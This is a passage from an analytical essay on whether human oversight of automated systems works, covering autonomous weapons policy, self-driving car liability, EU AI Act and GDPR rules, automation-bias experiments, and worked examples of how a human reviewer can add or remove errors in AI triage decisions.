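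Suppose an officer launches a drone that circles over an area until it detects an air-defence radar and then dives into it. Weapons like this have existed for decades. The enemy parks a radar truck beside a clinic. The officer would hold fire if she knew, but the drone senses only the radar signal, so it attacks. Tracking has failed, but tracing may still succeed. If she understood that the drone cannot recognise a clinic and launched it over a town anyway, she is responsible. If her instructors told her only that it finds radars, the responsibility lies with them or with whoever approved the weapon.

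The same drone might satisfy both conditions if it were limited to an hour over an empty desert, because there would be no clinics for it to fail to detect. Whether people control a weapon therefore depends on where and for how long they use it, as well as on its design.

The word "relevant" is a weakness in the definition. A hospital's managers, its doctors and the legislature may have different reasons for using a triage program, and it cannot follow all of them when they conflict. Somebody must decide whose reasons count, which raises the dispute about public authorisation again. Control alone does not make a decision right. A weapon could respond perfectly to the wishes of a commander who has badly misjudged what morality allows.

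### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, its human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and its maker, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the confused pilots stalled the plane. Many accounts blamed the pilots. Elish points out that automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, and then returned control to them when those conditions arose.

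A later case is less clear-cut. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but kept changing its classification of her, and that the software did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving, and had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

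It is fair to blame Vasquez for part of what happened. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone and could probably have avoided the crash if she had been watching the road. But Uber had given her a job that few people do well for long, and it had removed the safeguards that might have made up for her inattention. Charging only her with a crime is harder to justify.

A practical test of responsibility is whether the person had enough time, information and authority to prevent the harm. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is still coming into force in stages, follows this principle. While an approved car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how it drives, and the company behind the system answers to the regulator. Drivers keep other duties, such as having insurance, and must take over when the car issues a proper request. German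 law requires a human technical supervisor for driverless cars. Without enough time and information, that supervisor could be blamed for harm they couldn't prevent.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Where appropriate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation against one's own evidence or judgement. Under Article 26, a hospital that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

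These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, including triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act exempts purely military systems and leaves cars mostly to separate vehicle rules.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is mainly about correcting errors. It requires a design that makes effective oversight possible, but not evidence that overseers catch mistakes. It also does not make the overseer liable for the outcome, which is sensible given the case of Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver who pleaded guilty to endangerment after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian.

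The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's privacy law, is already in force and comes closer to protecting the person affected. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for health data.

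Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European data protection authorities have said that token human involvement does not exempt a decision, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change it. The *SCHUFA* judgment on credit scores went further, applying Article 22 even when a lender makes the final decision but relies heavily on the score. A hospital whose doctors must follow a computed priority score might therefore fall under Article 22 even if a doctor signs off on every decision. In an emergency, though, patients would usually be unable to exercise their right to contest the decision in time.

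### Loosening oversight in stages

Regulators can also change the amount of oversight as evidence accumulates. On 5 October 2026, with Utah's approval, Nolla Health began a pilot in which an AI issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. Becker's Hospital Review described the pilot's stages in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

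| Patients | What the physician does | What this can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves each prescription before it is issued | Prevents errors that the physician notices |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews each decision afterwards | Corrects errors after treatment may have begun |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Finds repeated errors, but misses most single ones |

The early stages would reveal a common fault but could easily miss a rare one. If the AI makes a serious mistake with 1 percent of patients, there is a 37 percent chance that it makes none in the first 100 cases, but less than a 1 percent chance that it makes none in the first 500. If it makes such a mistake with one patient in 1,000, there is a 61 percent chance that it makes none in the first 500. These figures hold only if the physician recognises every mistake.

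Responsibility also changes after the first 100 patients. Until then, a physician reviews each prescription and can answer for it. Later, if the weekly sample covers 20 patients out of 400, each patient has a 5 percent chance that a doctor will look at her case. The physician can then answer for the quality of the checks, but not for each patient's prescription. If a patient has a bad reaction, the company and the state that let it proceed should be responsible.

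This schedule seems reasonable for acne, since a patient can usually stop using a cream that irritates her skin. It would be much worse for ventilators, where a physician who reviews a refusal the next morning may find an error that nobody can correct. Staged loosening suits reversible decisions. For others, a hospital would need to run the program alongside its doctors for a long time before letting it decide anything.

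### American policy on autonomous weapons

American policy does not require a human to approve every attack. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the government regards "appropriate" as a flexible term, with no fixed level of judgment that suits every case. An official quoted by Breaking Defense (2023) said the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon system.

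The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons requires rigorous testing, and it requires the people who authorise or operate the weapons to take appropriate care and obey the law of war. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. But the directive does not apply to mines or cyber weapons, so it would not cover a landmine that used sensors to select its own targets.

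Congress may define the standard more precisely. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June. The bill would require systems that operators can supervise and stop, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. It would also set up a register of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

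The records would make tracing much easier, because investigators could find out what the weapon had detected and who had set its limits. The power to stop an attack helps only if the operator sees the problem in time. The draft also relies on the Pentagon's testing office to confirm that the weapons work against enemies who adapt, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

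The same bill urges the military to "maximize uses" of the technology. The president is also pressing for speed, and Weaver (2026) reported his order in June in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. In the autumn, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reported on the plans to set it up in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. If more weapons were in use, the flexible word "appropriate" would matter more because officers would have to interpret it in more situations.

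### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that decide by consensus. A review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Instead, as Jurist reports, a group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument". The states will decide afterward whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

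The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, with the United States, Russia and Israel among those opposed. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the draft still proposed late on the final night to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 in the morning, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

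Russia argued that the existing laws of war cover autonomous weapons, and said that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Supporters of a treaty replied that the existing laws were not designed for automated targeting. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the more specific reason that the people who use these weapons will probably not know whom or what they will strike, or when and where.

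Russia is right that existing law applies. A commander may not attack civilians, or cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, whatever weapon she uses. But she has to judge the likely harm before the attack, and the ICRC argues that she may lack the facts to do so. Current law does not specify how large an area a weapon may search, or for how long, before she can no longer judge that harm reliably. A treaty could set such limits, which would help to satisfy the tracking condition, much as sending the radar-seeking drone over an empty desert would.

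The Swiss chair called the outcome a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks, while ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Any one state can still block a binding protocol in 2028, so some observers want to move the talks elsewhere. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did this in the 1990s and had a treaty by 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, and several European countries near Russia decided to leave in 2025. A treaty on autonomous weapons might likewise bind mostly the countries least likely to use them, although it could also discourage other countries from using them, as the landmine treaty did for many years.

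## Whether human oversight works in practice

Draft treaties, the EU's AI Act and American military policy all rely on somebody noticing that a machine is about to do harm and stopping it. Lawmakers rarely ask for evidence that people can do this. Researchers have tested it, mostly in simulations, and their results give little reason to assume that adding a human supervisor makes a system safer.

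### A reviewer who adds errors

A hypothetical hospital program decides which emergency patients need an intensive care bed. It handles 10,000 patients a year and makes the wrong decision for 4 percent of them. The hospital then asks a doctor to review every decision. She catches half of the program's errors but wrongly overrides 3 percent of its correct decisions.

| | Program alone | Program and reviewer |
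|---|---|---|
| Program's errors that remain | 400 | 200 |
| Correct decisions wrongly overridden | 0 | 288 |
| Total errors | 400 | 488 |
| Error rate | 4% | 4.88% |

The doctor leaves 97 percent of the correct decisions alone, which sounds careful. But there are 24 correct decisions for every wrong one, so she adds more errors than she removes. If the program errs in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overrides a share *f* of its correct decisions, the total error rate is

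e(1 − c) + f(1 − e)

A doctor who reviews a program's decisions reduces errors only if c · e is greater than f(1 − e), where e is the program's error rate, c is the share of its errors she corrects, and f is the share of its correct decisions she wrongly overrides. With her values of c and f, the program would have to err in more than about 5.7 percent of cases. If it erred less often than that, she would introduce more errors than she corrected.

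The hospital might reasonably keep her anyway, because some errors do more harm than others. Suppose most of the errors she catches would have sent a dying patient to an ordinary ward, and most of the errors she adds give a bed to someone who didn't need it. Then 488 errors could lead to fewer deaths than 400, at least while the hospital has beds to spare.

She also protects patients against a sudden fault. If a bad update raised the program's error rate to 30 percent, she would cut it to about 17 percent at the same rates, and she would probably notice that something had gone wrong. The hospital could accept the 88 extra errors a year in exchange for that protection, though checking a sample of decisions might provide much of it with fewer extra errors.

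Others would keep her because she can explain a decision to the family and take responsibility for it. Anyone who, like Susienka, thinks patients have a claim to a human decision has to decide whether that claim justifies 88 more errors.

### Following bad advice

A reviewer may also miss errors because she defers to the machine. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) studied this with a simulated drone war. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say whether it had shown enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children,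 and the robot had told them it was fallible.

In the first experiment, 135 participants reversed their answers in 58.3 percent of the cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 percent to 53.8 percent after it did. In the second, 423 online participants reversed their answers in 67.3 percent of such cases, and their accuracy fell from 65 percent to 41.3 percent. The robot's appearance made little difference. A machine that only showed its verdict in a text box changed people's minds almost as often as a humanlike one.

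The participants were not trained soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to resemble real targeting. Deferring to the robot was also somewhat reasonable, because the symbol had disappeared and participants had only their memory to compare with the robot's answer. Those who deferred had been less confident to begin with. But participants couldn't tell that the robot's advice was worthless, and a real supervisor who sees only a machine's conclusion may be in the same position.

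An earlier study, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tails, with ten seconds or less for each. Participants then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random. Those with moderate knowledge of AI switched their answers after AI advice about 25 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for those who knew least and 16 percent for those who knew most. These figures include switches to the right answer, so they measure reliance on the AI rather than error.

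*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using the same task. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against a guide, cadets switched to the AI's answer about 8 percent of the time when it was wrong, compared with about 18 percent for the others, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task. The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the study cannot establish this.

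Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. This figure seems misleading, because the advice was correct in only about half of the trials, so people would have had to reject nearly all of the correct advice. The figure probably includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

People sometimes reject good advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, decided otherwise.

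The cadet and drone results are not directly comparable, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases of disagreement, but the large difference suggests that supervisors do better when they have evidence of their own. A doctor who can examine the patient is better able to catch an error than one who sees only a score.

People's reports of their own independence are weaker evidence, because people who defer to a machine do not always notice it. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, none of the participants with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." They may well have resisted its advice, since their task was a moral dilemma and not a test of memory.

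### People and machines together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks could be compared. On average, people working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

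The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell 0.54 below the AI alone when the AI was better. One of the reviewed studies, by Cabrera and colleagues, found both patterns with the same design.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
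| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, supervision will become harder as AI improves. A doctor who forecasts survival less accurately than the AI will also struggle to spot its mistakes.

These experiments mostly involved older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, published an update in *AutoAnalysis* on generative AI, which produces text or images. They drew on 420 papers and found the same pattern. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever did better alone, people or AI, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 results, since few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents also did most of the reviewing of papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the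 data may be wrong. The combinations did better when people and the AI handled different parts of the task, although other features of those experiments could explain this.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) offers a more hopeful reading of the older evidence. Only ten of the 74 papers in the 2024 review included experiments that told participants whether their answers were right, and without that feedback people could hardly learn when to trust the AI. When participants got both explanations and feedback, the human and AI together tended to beat the better of the two alone by 0.3, though the estimate is uncertain enough that there may have been no gain. When participants got explanations without feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.31. No experiment in the review deliberately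 varied the feedback, so something else may have caused the difference.

Feedback is hard to provide for many life-and-death decisions. A doctor who overrules a program and gives a patient a ventilator finds out whether the patient survives, but not whether the patient would have survived without it. An officer who calls off a strike on a house may never learn who was inside.

The timing of human review may also matter. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a review of 52 health-care studies by Liu and colleagues. In that review, clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when they and the AI worked in sequence, as happens when a doctor sees a case only after the program has finished with it.

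### An overseer with one option

A hospital could reduce bad overrides by limiting what the reviewer may do. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested such limits with 274 people who supervised a simulated delivery drone. The drone got into trouble ten times, and each time the participant had seven seconds to choose a response. There were six possible responses, and depending on the participant, an AI blocked none, two, four or five of them as unsafe. In the last round, every response led to a crash.

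Participants with a single option made better decisions than the others, because the option the AI left them was correct in every round but the last. They also felt less responsible for the crash. Participants with two options were no more accurate than those with six and felt about as responsible. So the restriction improved safety only when it left no choice between options. Participants could also reject every option, but they did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone.

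Feeling responsible is different from being responsible, and the participants were amateurs with nothing at stake. Still, the findings fit the Pittsburgh triage officer's situation fairly well. The officer must follow the points table, so may well feel that the table made the decision. Faas and colleagues also warn that designers may offer a pseudo-choice, for instance by adding a second option that nobody would sensibly pick. The overseer might then feel responsible for an outcome she had no real power to change, which would make her easier to scapegoat.

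### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks requirements for human oversight can do unintended harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 such policies and argues that people cannot do most of what the policies require. He says the policies then legitimise flawed algorithms, because they create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to the system's operators.

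The promise of human review can persuade an institution to adopt a program it might otherwise have refused, even if the review makes the results worse. Suppose a health ministry hesitates to buy a triage program that errs in 8 percent of cases, then approves it because doctors will check every decision. If the doctors catch a fifth of the errors but wrongly override 3 percent of the correct decisions, the error rate rises to about 9.2 percent.

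Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review. If a policy requires review without paying for the reviewers' time, even good reviewers will make hasty checks.

Green would make institutions responsible for oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that any proposed human oversight would work. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without democratic approval. This fits the view that the public must authorise such systems, and it rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency. But approval in advance cannot correct one patient's mistyped blood result, so a hospital would still need somebody to catch such errors.

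Defenders of oversight can also question Green's comparison. In both of Vaccaro and colleagues' reviews, people with an AI did better than people without one. A supervised program may therefore do better than the unaided official it replaces, even if the program alone would do better still. If a government will not let the program decide alone, it should compare the supervised program with the unaided official.

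Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing" to describe claims of human involvement that make a system look safer than anyone has shown it to be. It resembles greenwashing, in which companies understate the harm they do to the environment. Wilson and colleagues point out that some European protections apply only when a decision is fully automated, so companies have a reason to give a person a nominal role. The *SCHUFA* judgment has weakened that incentive but not removed it.

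They go too far, however, when they infer from the 2024 review that better models may lead to worse outcomes. The review found that a strong AI did worse with people than it did alone. If the intensive care program's error rate fell from 4 percent to 1 percent, the same doctor would raise it to 3.47 percent. Patients would still be better off than before, when the total was 4.88 percent. The improvement strengthens the case for changing the doctor's role, but it gives no reason to keep the worse program.

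### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The most disputed case concerns Lavender, the Israeli targeting software. Intelligence officers told *+972 Magazine* that they had spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli army disputed this account, saying its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition.

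Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong, citing a later *Washington Post* investigation. They think the strikes reflected how much certainty commanders required before attacking. The army has not published records of how long the checks took.

If the officers were right, the checks could catch very few errors. In twenty seconds, an officer might notice that the system had marked a woman, but not that it had confused a militant with another man of the same name. At that pace, one officer would need only about 206 hours to check all 37,000 people the system had reportedly marked.

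If Kahn and colleagues are right, longer checks might not have saved many more people. An officer who spends an hour on a file will still approve the strike if the rules allow a high risk of error. Both accounts could be true, since commanders who accept a high risk of error have little reason to insist on long checks.

### The insurer's algorithm

In November 2023, patients' families sued the US insurer UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota over its use of nH Predict, a program that estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. In the case, which is still under way, they allege that UnitedHealth used the program's estimates in place of doctors' judgement to cut off care for older people on its Medicare Advantage plans, which are privately run alternatives to the government's health insurance.

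UnitedHealth denies this, saying that the program only helps staff and families plan a patient's care and that coverage decisions follow the government's criteria. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* that the case has survived a major challenge and that the company has had to hand over internal information. Zachary (2026), in *Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct*, reports a March 2026 order to produce documents about the program. Both writers are critics of the industry, but these are facts about the proceedings. The court has not decided whether the families' central allegation is true.

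The best-known figure in the case is the families' allegation that more than 90 percent of denials were reversed when patients appealed. Posts on social media have turned this into a 90 percent error rate, but the reversals alone don't show how many of all the denials were wrong. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would re-examine the other 9,980 denials. The true error rate could be far lower than 90 percent, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. It could also be high, because many patients may be too ill to appeal.

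The most relevant evidence about oversight is a 2023 report by the medical news site STAT that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the days the program predicted. If that is accurate, a reviewer had the formal power to disagree with the program, but she would have had to miss her target to say that a patient needed another week. The documents could show whether such targets existed and how often staff departed from the program's estimates.

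### What better oversight would take

Defenders of oversight can reply that these failures come from poor working conditions, which an institution can change. Lack of time is the easiest to fix. At ten minutes each, reviewing all 10,000 intensive care decisions would take 1,667 hours, roughly a year's work for one doctor. A hospital that will not pay for this should not claim that a doctor reviews every decision.

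The doctor could be more useful if she reviewed only the cases in which the program's confidence is lowest. Suppose she reviews 1,000 of the 10,000 cases, and they contain 300 of the program's 400 errors. If she catches half of those 300 errors and wrongly overrides 3 percent of the 700 correct decisions, the total falls to 271 errors, or 2.71 percent. Her review now reduces errors, whereas reviewing every case increased them, and it takes a tenth of the time. But the low-confidence cases may also be harder for her, and she will never see the errors the program makes with high confidence.

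She also needs information that the program did not use, such as how the patient looks and what the nurses have noticed. If she records her own judgement before she sees the program's, it will be possible to check later who was right. She may still defer to the program, since Holbrook and colleagues' participants also answered first and then mostly reversed their answers when the robot disagreed.

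Human oversight works only if the reviewer can actually reject the program's recommendations. A hospital could record every override and the reasons for it, have someone outside the department examine a sample, and ban targets for how often reviewers agree with the program. If a reviewer never overrides the program, either its recommendations are excellent or she has stopped checking them.

Tests with known errors can tell these apart. Airports already do this kind of test with software that inserts images of guns and knives into X-rays of real luggage to see whether screeners notice. A hospital could give the doctor 200 old cases with deliberately wrong recommendations. If she caught 100, her true detection rate would probably lie between 43 and 57 percent. The planted cases might also keep her alert, because people miss more errors when a system is almost always right, according to a review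 cited by Kahn and colleagues.

The hospital also has to measure how often the doctor overrules correct decisions, which takes more cases because the rate is low. If the program errs in 4 percent of cases and she catches half of those errors, she does more harm than good once she overrides more than about 2.1 percent of its correct decisions. Telling that rate apart from 3 percent would take roughly 1,300 cases with known correct answers, and many hospitals would have to pool their results. Old records can show that a program misread a blood test, but nobody could supply the correct answer to some other questions, such as whether it should have given the ventilator to the patient with more years to live.
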